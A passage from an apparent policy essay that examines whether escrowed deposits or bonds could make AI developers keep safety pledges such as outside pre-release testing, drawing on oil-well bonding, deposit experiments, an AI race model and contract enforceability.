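Much of the increase may never take effect. The BLM has postponed the deadline for the new statewide minimum from June 22, 2026, to June 22, 2027, according to its notice *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*. In June 2026 it also proposed returning to the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000, and asked whether to restore nationwide bonds. The comment period closed on August 24, and the BLM does not appear to have issued a final rule.

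The Bureau of Land Management (2026) argues that high bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that it can raise individual bonds after reviewing an operator's risks. Its current policy requires any operator with more than half its wells idle to post a bond for the full cleanup cost. Matching bonds to risk is sensible, since a uniform minimum charges careful operators as much as reckless ones. But it depends on officials asking for more money from companies that are already struggling, and they rarely did this when the minimums were last this low.

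The people at risk from abandoned wells have little say in the size of the bond. KFGO's *Interior's oil rule changes silence landowners, put land at risk, groups say* (2026) describes Donald Nelson, a North Dakota rancher who owns his land, while the federal government owns the minerals under it. If an operator abandons a well on that land, Nelson is left with it. Small operators objected to the 2024 bond increase, and a government that wants more drilling has a reason to listen to them. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race would be tempted in the same way to let their deposits shrink.

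### When bonds work

The economist James Boyd (2002) reviewed American rules of this kind in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*. He concluded that they had significantly improved deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, despite flaws such as letting companies qualify based on their own balance sheets.

David Gerard (2000), in *The Law and Economics of Reclamation Bonds*, treated bonds as a supplement to reputation and legal liability. A mining company that will need more permits has a reason to restore its land even if the bond is smaller than the cost. This helps explain why operators plug wells even though federal bonds are so low. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil regulator, says operators responsibly plug about 86 percent of wells. The bond matters most when a company is on its last wells and has no future permits to lose.

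*Limits to Environmental Bonds*, by Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, draws on labor economics, which had long asked why employers so rarely make workers post bonds for good conduct. It identifies three obstacles: the party holding the money may invent a breach to keep it, the party posting it may not have the cash, and the law may restrict such contracts. The exits in Texas illustrate the shortage of cash. Invented breaches are less of a danger with wells, because a court can have the site inspected. An AI developer would worry about them more if it could lose its bond over a judgment such as "inadequate risk management."

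It is hard to set the size of a bond for harms that nobody has seen before. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, observed that companies have little incentive to look for such harms in their own new products. One remedy is to base the deposit on the worst plausible harm and refund part of it as research rules that harm out, so that the company gets money back by investigating. By contrast, under the arrangement that worried Karnofsky at Anthropic, a company that found its model dangerous would only have made trouble for itself. The drawback of the refundable deposit is that no company could afford it if the worst plausible harm is a catastrophe.

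The deposit behind a promise to do something specific, such as plugging a well, can be much smaller than the harm from breaking the promise. Boomhower roughly estimated the damage from an orphan well in Texas at $119,900, most of it from the risk to groundwater, while plugging and cleaning up a well cost the state about $14,300. A bond somewhat above the cost of plugging would give a company reason to do the work and prevent most of the damage, even though the bond could not cover all the damage if the company left the well unplugged.

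### Postponing the duty or selling it

A company can also avoid forfeiture without openly defaulting. The duty to plug a Texas well generally begins when it stops producing. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that companies often keep a well producing a minimal amount because plugging it would cost tens of thousands of dollars. When a landowner complained, the Railroad Commission replied that the wells on the lease were all producing. If that was accurate, the operator had not broken the rule, so the bond had no effect. AI developers that decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold can postpone their duties even more easily. A duty triggered by a fixed date, or by output falling below a set minimum, would be harder to avoid.

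Operators can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. In a study reported by NBER, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman examined hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tended to go to low-value firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not been sold. The gap was about 9 points between wells that large firms sold to small ones and wells that large firms kept.

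Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since small firms with low costs can run old wells profitably, and wells sold to them were more likely to stay in production. But that doesn't explain why idle wells went unplugged. Texas law tries to stop sellers from avoiding cleanup costs this way. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *New Bond, Letter of Credit, or Cash Deposit* requires the buyer of a well to file new security. This protects the public only if the new security is large enough, because the seller's wealth is no longer available to pay for cleanup. An AI developer that moved a model into a thinly funded subsidiary would raise the same problem.

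### What an inspector can see

The most important difference between a well and an AI safeguard is that an outsider can check the well more easily. An unplugged well stays where it is, so an inspector can visit it next month or in ten years, and the operator can't make it look as if it was plugged on time. The authorities can therefore hold the bond until they have confirmed that the well is plugged.

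The bond can be small if the operator is certain to lose it for leaving a well unplugged. Leaving aside fines and reputation, $71,000 would then be enough to make plugging an average federal well worthwhile. If inspectors could prove only one in twenty failures to plug, the bond would have to be $1.42 million.

Some misconduct is hard to detect even at a well. Operators sometimes dump junk down the hole, which the Railroad Commission says can raise the cost of plugging tenfold, and the state may not discover it until its own crew starts work. Much of what AI developers promise is similarly hard to check. If a company skips a test or turns off its monitoring during an internal project, the model it releases may look the same to outsiders. A skipped test is also harder to remedy than a neglected well. The state can plug the well years late and still stop the leak, but nobody can go back and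 test a model before its release.

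## Experiments with deposits and fines

The Texas bond rule drove out the worst drillers and also changed how others behaved, so the effect of the money at risk is hard to isolate. In a laboratory, researchers can change the penalty alone and see every breach. Most experiments use a public goods game, in which players decide how much to give to something that benefits everyone, including those who give nothing.

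### Why a large enough deposit works

Suppose four players have $40 each, and each can put $20 into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund pays 40 cents to each of the four. If all of them contribute, each ends with $52, compared with $40 if none do. But a player who puts in $20 gets only $8 of it back, so each is $12 better off keeping the money, whatever the others do.

*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes adding a step before this game in which each player may pay a deposit to a neutral third party. If everyone pays, the third party refunds only those who then contribute the agreed amount. If anyone declines, it refunds every deposit and the players play the ordinary game. The table shows what one player ends up with in the example after all four have paid a $15 deposit.

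| | Other three contribute | Other three keep their money |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute, with or without a deposit | $52 | $28 |
| Keep the $20, no deposit | $64 | $40 |
| Keep the $20 and lose the deposit | $49 | $25 |

Without the deposit, keeping the money is $12 better in both columns. With it, contributing is $3 better in both, so a player doesn't need to trust the others or guess what they will do. An earlier version of the paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), gives the general condition:

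deposit > (a − b) × contribution

Here a is what it costs a player to contribute one dollar and b is what the player gets back from it. In the example this is (1 − 0.4) × $20, or $12. The condition is the same as in the model of strategic default when detection is certain and there is no fine or loss of reputation.

Players must be able to afford both the deposit and the contribution. If the third party could prove only half of the breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $24, and a player with $40 could not pay that and still contribute $20. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious goal into yearly steps, so that players get their deposits back each year and can reuse the money.

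They also point out that the third party needs very little power, because it only has to keep money it already holds and can require the players to prove that they contributed. Requiring such proof from developers would help with AI safety pledges, since a developer has better access to its own test records than any outsider. But proving that it never trained a model without the promised safeguards would be harder than proving a payment with a receipt.

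### Why everyone has to post a deposit

Players also have to be willing to pay the deposit. Suppose the other three have paid. If the fourth pays too, everyone contributes and the fourth ends with $52. If the fourth refuses, the agreement collapses and the fourth ends with $40. If someone else has already refused, paying costs nothing, because the third party returns the money. Paying is therefore never worse than refusing and is sometimes $12 better.

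Now suppose the agreement takes effect as soon as three players have paid. The fourth can stay out, keep the $20 and still collect 40 cents on each dollar the other three contribute, for a total of $64. The three members end with $44 each, which is still more than they would have without an agreement. In theory, according to McEvoy's *Not it*, players in such cases should hurry to be the first to opt out, so that those still undecided have to bear the cost.

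Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested both versions with real players. Deposits brought groups close to the best total outcome available when the agreement required everyone to join, but they were far less effective, and in some cases made matters worse, when it required only some players to join.

Other experiments, including some without deposits, support the same conclusion. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports that punishing members who broke an agreement did not improve compliance unless players also faced enforcement for staying out. In McEvoy (2008), requiring everyone to join significantly increased contributions. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that groups often came close to the best outcome when all players had to take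 part in negotiating a lowest common denominator.

Requiring everyone to join gives every player a veto. If two players expect each other to refuse, neither can save the agreement by joining alone, and Gerber and Wichardt acknowledge that nobody paying is also a stable outcome. Their mechanism also assumes that every player gains from full cooperation. If one of the four got back only 20 cents for each dollar in the fund, that player would pay $20 and receive only $16 when everyone contributed fully. That player would therefore refuse to join, and the other three would lose their agreement.

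Smaller deposits may still help. A later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that deposits remained highly effective when players were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Even deposits too small to put contributing in a player's own financial interest helped groups cooperate. A $5 deposit in the example would leave a cheater $7 ahead, but paying it shows the others that a player is willing to take part, and many people will contribute if they expect others to. Evidence on low fines is mixed. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which they had no significant effect and one in which they raised contributions.

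### Players who write their own pledges

The deposit mechanism fixes the required contribution before anyone pays, whereas AI developers write their own safety frameworks. An experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues comes closer to the developers' situation. They recruited 371 people from the National University of Singapore's subject pool and put them in groups of three. In each round, every player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Production earned money but also raised everyone's risk of a disaster, which wiped out a player's earnings for that round. The group did best if each player produced 19.2 units, while purely selfish players would produce 25.8.

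In some groups, the players proposed their own limits, voted on them, and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. In others, they also paid an automatic fine for every unit above their limit. The researchers set the fine high enough to produce the best outcome if everyone joined and made an ambitious pledge.

The fines raised compliance from about 90 percent to 98 percent, but they did not reduce production. Players averaged 23.5 units with no pledges, 23.6 with pledges alone and 24.0 with pledges and fines. The average pledge under the fines was 26.3 units, more than a selfish player would want to produce. With fines, 19 percent of pledges were below what the player had previously produced, compared with 33 percent without fines, although that difference was not statistically clear.

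Developers can avoid fines under California's SB 53 in the same way, by promising little. A regulator that looked only at compliance in this experiment would have concluded that the fines worked. Cherry and McEvoy's game differed from this one in several ways, but the comparison suggests that their deposits succeeded in large part because the requirement was fixed and everyone had to join.

### A model of an AI race with punishable pledges

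In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical model, with no human players, to study whether it is better to punish every developer that takes risks or only those that promised not to.

Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work toward a prize worth 10,000. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost 1, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. The two also share market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins the prize, or they split it if they tie. A winner that skipped precautions may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

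On these numbers, two careful developers earn an average of 51 each per round. Two careless ones finish sooner and earn 77 each if they avoid disaster, so a pair is better off being careful only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 percent. But a careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize and earns about 152. Because developers in the model copy whichever strategies earn more, this larger payoff makes carelessness spread unless the risk is at least about 78 percent.

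Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge before the race that binds them only if both agree to it. The developers have five possible strategies.

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge and punish | Yes | Careful if the other also pledges, and punishes a cheater; careless if there is no agreement |
| Pledge only | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
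| Refuse and race | No | Always careless |
| Refuse but stay safe | No | Always careful |

Punishment reduces a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. It also slows the developer that imposes it, by 0.3 in one setting and by 1 in another. In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheaters without slowing the other developer.

| Risk of disaster | Free race | Punish all carelessness | Punish only broken pledges |
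|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 33 percent | Careless, and both gain | Too careful when punishment is cheap and strong | Mostly careless, after openly refusing to pledge |
| About 33 to 78 percent | Careless, though both would gain from care | Often still careless when punishing is expensive | Mostly careful |
| Above about 78 percent | Careful | Careful | Careful |

Punishable pledges therefore work better than a free race when risk is in the middle range. They work better than blanket punishment when risk is low, because blanket punishment would deter developers from moving fast even though both would gain from it. They also work better than blanket punishment in much of the middle range if punishers lose a lot by punishing. When punishment is inefficient, some cheaters survive. At high risk, pledges and blanket punishment give much the same result because developers are careful anyway.

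The advantage at low risk depends on which losses the model includes. In the model, a careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but no one else is harmed, so a 30 percent chance of disaster falls in the range where carelessness is "collectively preferred." If the model included harm to the public, that range would shrink, and for catastrophic harm it might nearly disappear. Letting developers refuse the pledge and race would then be a serious weakness of the scheme.

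The model's payoffs also include no chance that a cheater escapes notice or that a careful developer is punished by mistake, so q is effectively 1. If the risk of disaster is 50 percent and punishment lasts for the whole race, a cheater that escapes punishment earns an average of 76 per round against a careful partner, compared with 51 for honesty. Cheating would then yield more than honesty on average if the chance of being caught fell below about one third.

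Most pledgers in the model promise to be careful only if the other developer does too. This avoids Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, which is that careless rivals would take the lead. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which pledgers stay careful regardless, and it produced similar levels of safety.

### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also increase the behavior it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes came late, and a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. Lateness hardly changed at the four centers without a fine. When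 the six centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. At 10 shekels it was a bargain, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Or parents may have learned how the center would respond to lateness. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the center would expel their child. The small fine suggested that the worst consequence was quite mild. Either explanation could account for why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

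The day-care result is famous but rests on only ten centers and one very small fine. Small charges often work. In 2002 Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90 percent. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles notes that the Irish government had explained the tax as a way to protect the environment, while the day-care centers gave parents no moral reason for the fine. Del Ponte and colleagues had considered that fines might weaken people's own motivation to cut production, but compliance in their experiment rose.

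In 1984, the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which is paid to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. People are more likely to treat a penalty as a price when it is small compared with what they gain, when paying it ends their obligation, and when nobody tells them that the act is wrong. A developer that forfeits a deposit and may then carry on as before has in effect bought an exemption. The forfeiture looks more like a sanction if the developer still owes the promised safety test.

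Companies may feel less guilt than parents do, but a small deposit could still weaken the reaction of their staff and customers to a breach. In the earlier numerical example, a breach has an expected cost of 30.5 with no deposit, and 30 of that is lost trust. Suppose a deposit of 15 makes people feel that the company has paid for its breach, and the loss of trust falls to 20. With the fine of 1 and an even chance of punishment, the expected cost is then 0.5 × 16 + 20 = 28, so the deposit has made default more attractive. The deposit needed to deter a breach would also rise from 139 to 159.

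### From students to a few large companies

The participants in Singapore earned an average of about $8 for half an hour. Companies with billions at stake would study the rules much more carefully, so a large deposit should work on them at least as well as on students. But companies would also be better at finding ways around the rules, such as making unambitious pledges.

Results that depend on players' goodwill are less likely to carry over to AI developers. Even without pledges, players in Singapore produced somewhat less than purely self-interested players would. Cherry and McEvoy's small deposits also worked even though players could still gain by cheating, so some players passed up that gain. Company directors may feel less free to do so with shareholders' money. Relying on a deposit smaller than a frontier developer's expected gain from a breach would therefore be risky.

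The finding about participation probably applies to companies, because an outsider gains from other companies' restraint just as an outsider in the game does. A unanimous agreement is easier to negotiate among a few leading developers than among hundreds of drillers. But the six companies that signed the White House Accord did not include Mistral or any Chinese developer. An agreement that requires unanimity only among its own members can leave competitors free to race. Requiring every serious competitor in the world to join would allow any one of them to block the agreement, and a developer that expects to win the race may have good reason to refuse.

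The race model should be read with the most caution because its results depend entirely on its assumptions. Han and colleagues report that as the number of developers grows beyond two, the range in which they choose safety without a pledge disappears. The punishment in the model also differs from a fine or a lost deposit because it slows the cheater down, so the cheater loses the race. A company with Anthropic's revenue could forfeit $100 million without delaying the training of its next model by a day. To match the race model, the penalty would have to take away time or computing power, for example by stopping the company's largest training runs for several months.

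## Putting collateral behind an AI safety pledge

In the deposit experiments, researchers wrote the rules, held the money and saw every breach. An AI developer and the people who doubt its word would need a contract that sets the rules, names who holds the money and specifies how breaches will be detected. Several proposals would put money behind AI safety, but the most developed ones pay out when an AI system causes harm. A developer can skip a promised test and cause no harm for years, so these schemes give it only an indirect reason to run the test.

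### Bonds that pay when harm occurs

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors hand over money, which a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, typically for three to five years. The investors collect high interest during that time. If the disaster happens, the money pays for the damage, and if it doesn't, the investors get their money back.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) applies this design to AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The developer defines in advance which bad outcome triggers a payout, an independent auditor rates the system, and investors decide what return they want. In the paper's model, investors accept a lower return if they expect the system to do more good, and usually also if the developer discloses enough to make the system's behavior more predictable. Safer developers would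 therefore pay less for their cover.

Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand more interest if the developer chooses a trigger that is too narrow or too vague. That is plausible for a vague trigger, but a narrow one protects investors because they lose their money less often, and in the paper's model a less likely payout means a lower return. A developer could therefore get cover at low interest by choosing an event that will almost never happen, much as it can satisfy California's law by promising little.

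Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, estimate the cost of a similar bond covering disasters such as an AI-run attack on the power grid. They assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, investors would want another four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the sum covered each year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. Reti heads a startup that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, which gives him a commercial interest in such a market.

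In both designs, investors lose their principal if a disaster happens, while the developer keeps its own money. The developer's incentive to be careful is a lower interest rate, which Reti and Weil would tie to an independent safety index. If a better score cut one developer's rate from 14 to 10 percent on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year, about as much as Anthropic takes in every half hour.

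Investors would also struggle to price the risk. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and suggests a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. Since each member would help pay for the others' disasters, each would have a reason to inspect the others.

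*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a bond that a company running an AI agent would post with its own money. The company would lose the bond if the agent did verified harm while acting within its authorized limits. In return, the bond would cap the company's liability for such harm.

Any bond meant to cover a disaster has to be very large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether leading developers could pay $20 billion in damages, a figure chosen because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of it. A deposit that backs a specific promise, such as a promise to plug an oil well, can be much smaller.

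### Bonds that pay when someone breaks a rule

Fine-insured bounties, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, come closer to securing a pledge. The law sets a fine for each offense, and whoever proves the offense collects the fine as a bounty. Everyone subject to the law must either have an insurer that guarantees payment or post a bond. Becker and Stigler similarly proposed in 1974 that private enforcers keep the fines they win. If the law forbade releasing untested models, an employee who proved a breach could become rich, and the insurer would charge careless developers more. But a legislature would first have to set a fine much larger than California's.

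Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss using escrow to back governments' promises. They worry that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. To reassure the rival, the United States could hand money, other assets or computing power to a third party, and forfeit them if it used AI to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and see three difficulties with it. The United States could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack. A politically acceptable deposit might be too small to deter it. And a country with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force.

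Deposits also appear in proposals for AI agents that do business on their own. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent deposits computing time and loses it if it violates a contract, though the paper leaves the details to later work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which agents that run AI companies agree not to pass certain capability thresholds without safeguards, as long as others do the same. Software could carry out the agreement automatically, but a user might escape it by shutting the agent down.

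| Proposal | What triggers the loss | Who loses the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk bonds | Harm that the developer defined in advance | Investors |
| AI catastrophe bonds | A court award, a measurable event, or total losses across the industry | Investors |
| Bond for running an AI agent | Verified harm within the agent's authorized limits | The company running the agent |
| Fine-insured bounties | A proven violation of a law | The insurer, or the violator if it posted its own bond |
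| Escrow for governments | Breaking a promise of restraint | The government |
| Computing deposits for agents | Violating a contract | The agent |

None of these proposals is designed for an AI company's promise to the public about its own testing. No developer appears to have signed a contract under which it would lose a deposit for breaking such a promise.

### A bond for outside testing before release

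The hypothetical pledge used earlier to sort broken promises was to let an outside laboratory test each new model before release. It is a good candidate for the first such bond because releases are public. The bond could be written with these terms.

| Element | Term |
|---|---|
| Pledge | No customer will use a new model until a named laboratory has completed a published list of tests, or has had full access for six weeks |
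| Changes | The text on the day of the deposit governs, and weakening it is a breach unless the arbitrators agreed first |
| Trigger | A customer uses the model before the laboratory certifies that it has finished or that the six weeks are over |
| Judge | Three arbitrators, appointed before any dispute |
| Holder | A trust company that does no other business with the developer |
| Recipient | 1 percent to the first person to report the breach, the rest to the US Treasury |
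| Term | Covers every model whose training begins within a year of the deposit |
| Release | 90 days after the laboratory certifies the last of those models, or after the developer abandons it |

The six-week limit keeps a slow laboratory from blocking a model indefinitely. It also makes it hard for a developer to claim that it was unable to keep the promise, since it can wait if its laboratory is not ready. The six weeks should start only when the laboratory confirms that it has full access. Otherwise, the developer could withhold the model until the time runs out.

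The pledge requires the developer to complete the tests, not to pass them. This is a weakness, because the developer could release a model that did alarmingly badly. But it means the arbitrators would only have to compare two dates. If the bond required a pass, they would have to interpret ambiguous results like those that troubled Anthropic, and would make more mistakes. The laboratory could publish its findings, so the public would at least know if a developer released a dangerous model.

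The contract has to define "new model" and "customer" carefully. The disputes Gallagher describes at Google and xAI were about whether a company's own rules covered a particular release, so the bond should list every exception and cover previews. The laboratory could record a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, and the contract could treat any later version that scores much higher on named tests as a new model.

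The bond covers every model the laboratory starts training during the year, and the deposit stays in escrow until the laboratory has dealt with all of them. This addresses the first of Patell and Guest's difficulties. If the bond expired after a year, a laboratory could wait for it to expire and then release a finished model untested.

The developer could name one arbitrator and a state attorney general another, and those two could choose the third. The laboratory should not be the judge, because it may want the developer's business next year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could supply suitable laboratories. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require the largest developers, about five companies, to hire a licensed independent organization for ongoing assessment.

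### How large the deposit would have to be

Anthropic's reported revenue allows a rough calculation, although the company has not proposed such a bond.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in six weeks | $7.8 billion | Six thirteenths of the $17 billion Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Cost of keeping the pledge (c) | $785 million | Assumes that a six-week delay loses a tenth of that revenue |
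| Loss of trust, staff and customers (R) | $200 million | Assumption |
| Fine (F) | $1 million | California's maximum, assuming the pledge is in the framework the state can enforce |
| Chance that a breach leads to forfeiture (q) | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Yearly cost of locking up the money | 8 percent | Assumption about what the company could earn on it elsewhere, beyond the interest in escrow |

The formula for the smallest sufficient deposit gives K = (785 − 200)/0.5 − 1, or about $1.17 billion. That is a little over six days of Anthropic's revenue. Keeping it in escrow would cost about $94 million a year, even if the company never broke the pledge.

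The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to one assumption | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| None | $1.17 billion |
| q is 0.9 | $650 million |
| q is 0.1 | $5.8 billion |
| The delay loses a fifth of revenue | $2.7 billion |
| The delay loses 2.5 percent of revenue | None |
| R is zero | $1.57 billion |
| Arbitrators wrongly punish one compliant developer in 20 | $1.3 billion |

The weakest assumption is that the company loses a tenth of its revenue. Many customers might keep using the old model and buy the new one six weeks later, so the true loss could be much smaller. But a customer who switched to a rival during the delay might stay there for years. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a company that serves fewer customers needs less computing power.

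The government may already be imposing some of the delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If officials hold a model back for four weeks and the laboratory tests it during that time, the pledge adds only two weeks, so a smaller deposit is enough.

An even chance of forfeiture (q = 0.5) allows for disputes over what counts as a new model, reluctant arbitrators, and courts that may not enforce the bond, though it may seem low for an event as visible as a product launch. If clear wording raised q to 0.9, the developer could deposit about $520 million less and save more than $40 million a year.

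The catastrophe bond market that Reti and Weil envisage would be too small to supply this sum, since its initial capacity for five developers would be less than half the deposit for one. And if outside investors put up the money, they would bear the loss instead of the developer.

A fixed deposit would also become too small as the company grew, just as the federal bonds on oil wells became too small. The contract could instead set the deposit at about 7 percent of the latest quarter's revenue and require the developer to top it up as revenue grows. Small developers would then deposit much less, which would partly address Shavell's worry that asset requirements exclude responsible firms.

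### Who should receive the money

Anyone who would receive the $1.17 billion deposit after a breach has a strong incentive to allege one. If the arbitrators wrongly took the deposit from a compliant developer one time in 20, the developer would lose $58 million on average, in addition to the $94 million a year it costs to lock up the money. Rivals would be the worst recipients, because they would also gain from the disruption.

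A recipient can also be too lenient. Suppose a charity that funds safety research would get the money and could drop the case. Facing an even chance of $1.17 billion or nothing, it might settle for $300 million. The developer would then have paid $300 million and lost $200 million in trust to save $785 million. The recipient should therefore have no power to settle.

*Resourced Authority* avoids both problems by burning the bond, so that nobody receives it. This removes the profit from a false accusation, but also any reward for proving a true one. Paying 1 percent of the bond, about $11.7 million, to the first person who reports the breach would help. It might persuade an employee to come forward despite fearing the loss of a job or shares, as Kahn's sources at OpenAI did. False reports should be easy to refute when the question is whether a certificate came before a launch.

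The Treasury is a reasonable recipient of the rest because $1.17 billion makes almost no difference to the federal budget, so officials have little financial reason to invent a breach. They may have political reasons to overlook one, but under these terms the federal government neither holds the money nor chooses an arbitrator.

### Would a court enforce it?

Courts often refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, compares how far different countries let the sum agreed for a breach exceed the actual loss. English courts have been fairly permissive since a 2015 Supreme Court decision. They now reject such a term only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that interest can go beyond compensation. German judges cannot reduce penalties that merchants have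 agreed to, while Austrian judges can.

American law is stricter. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. A penalty in a bond is also unenforceable under that section to the extent that it exceeds the loss. If a developer skipped a test and nothing bad happened, the Treasury would have lost nothing that a court could easily measure. A judge might therefore order the trust company to return most of the deposit.

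One solution is for the contract to permit an untested release for a fee of $1.17 billion, instead of forbidding the release and penalizing it. The rule against penalties applies to payments for breach, and a release the contract permits would not be a breach. Bauer treats such drafting as a substitute for a penalty clause, one that limits the damage from a strict rule. But it also turns the sanction into a price, which might make untested releases more common, as fines for late pickup did at day-care centers in Haifa.

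A legislature could solve the problem more directly by requiring the bond, as states do for mines and wells. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a railroad had promised Rhode Island that it would finish a line by a set date and had backed the promise with a $100,000 bond, secured by a deposit. The US Supreme Court let the state keep the full amount without proving any loss, because the bond was a condition of a law that benefited the railroad. A law that gave AI developers something in return for the bond, such as a limit on some of their liability, would resemble that arrangement.

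Without such a law, the parties could choose English law and make the penalty more proportionate. The arbitrators could take one forty-second of the deposit, about $28 million, for each day of testing that the developer skipped. The developer would lose the full $1.17 billion only if it released a model without any testing. Under the example's assumptions, this scale still removes the gain from releasing early, however many days are skipped.

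How courts treat the first few bonds could matter a great deal. In Bauer's model, courts enforce large sums only if they see that such promises protect something real, but the promises can protect it only if courts enforce large sums. Either strict or permissive law can therefore persist. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model instead of estimating it from court decisions. Applying it to safety bonds is an extrapolation, since Bauer is writing about promises to keep people capable of overriding AI.

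### Could the company undo it?

Companies have trouble binding themselves because the people who make a rule can usually repeal it. A board can ask shareholders to amend the charter, and a nonprofit that owns the company can decide not to enforce a safety pledge. If breaking the pledge meant destroying the company's model or chips, creditors would object, and so might a government that considered those assets important to national security.

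Cash in escrow is harder to recover because the board no longer controls it. The developer would more likely leave the deposit in place and try to release the model through someone else, for example by transferring it to a subsidiary, licensing it to a partner or selling it to another company. The pledge should therefore cover anyone who gets the model from the developer. Any change to the contract should also need the arbitrators' consent, so that the developer and the trust company cannot cancel it on their own.

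No wording can protect the deposit from a legislature. Congress could order the trust company to return it, and might do so if it thought testing was helping a foreign rival. This is one more reason to assume that q is below 1.

### When the stakes outgrow the deposit

Patell and Guest note that a sum that seems substantial today could look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. The same could happen to a developer on a smaller scale. If releasing a model six weeks early would gain it $100 billion, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the deposit would have to be about $200 billion.

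Some kinds of collateral become more valuable as the stakes rise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping chips in a place that the United States does not control but letting it use them remotely. A developer could similarly give a trustee control over one of its data centers and keep working there. If the developer broke the pledge, the trustee would shut it out for several months. The developer would not have to leave a large sum idle, and the lockout would slow it down, as the punishment does in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race. The trustee could rent the chips to others during the lockout, which might reduce objections from lenders and the government.

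Shares pledged as collateral would also rise in value with the company. Suppose that breaking the pledge would raise the company's value by 10 percent, and that q is 0.5. Leaving aside fines and reputation, the existing owners would have to risk losing about 18 percent of the company for the collateral to deter them, whether the company is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion. However, whoever stood to receive so many shares would have an enormous interest in the verdict, and managers who owned few shares might not care much about the owners' loss.

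Neither form of collateral would deter a developer that expected a single model to give it a permanent and overwhelming lead. A deposit works better against ordinary commercial temptation, such as the wish to launch before a competitor.

### Hidden triggers, modest pledges and bad rules

The testing bond applies to every new model, dangerous or not, so it does not add to the pressure Karnofsky described to find that a model is below a threshold. But it also delays harmless models, and it does not cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Covering internal use would make the bond more protective but would lower q, because outsiders could not see a breach.

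A bond cannot make a developer promise anything ambitious, just as fines could not in the Singapore experiment. A developer that chooses its own tests could pick ones that take only an afternoon. An outside body should therefore write the list of tests, and governments or large customers could refuse to recognize a bond that uses a weaker list.

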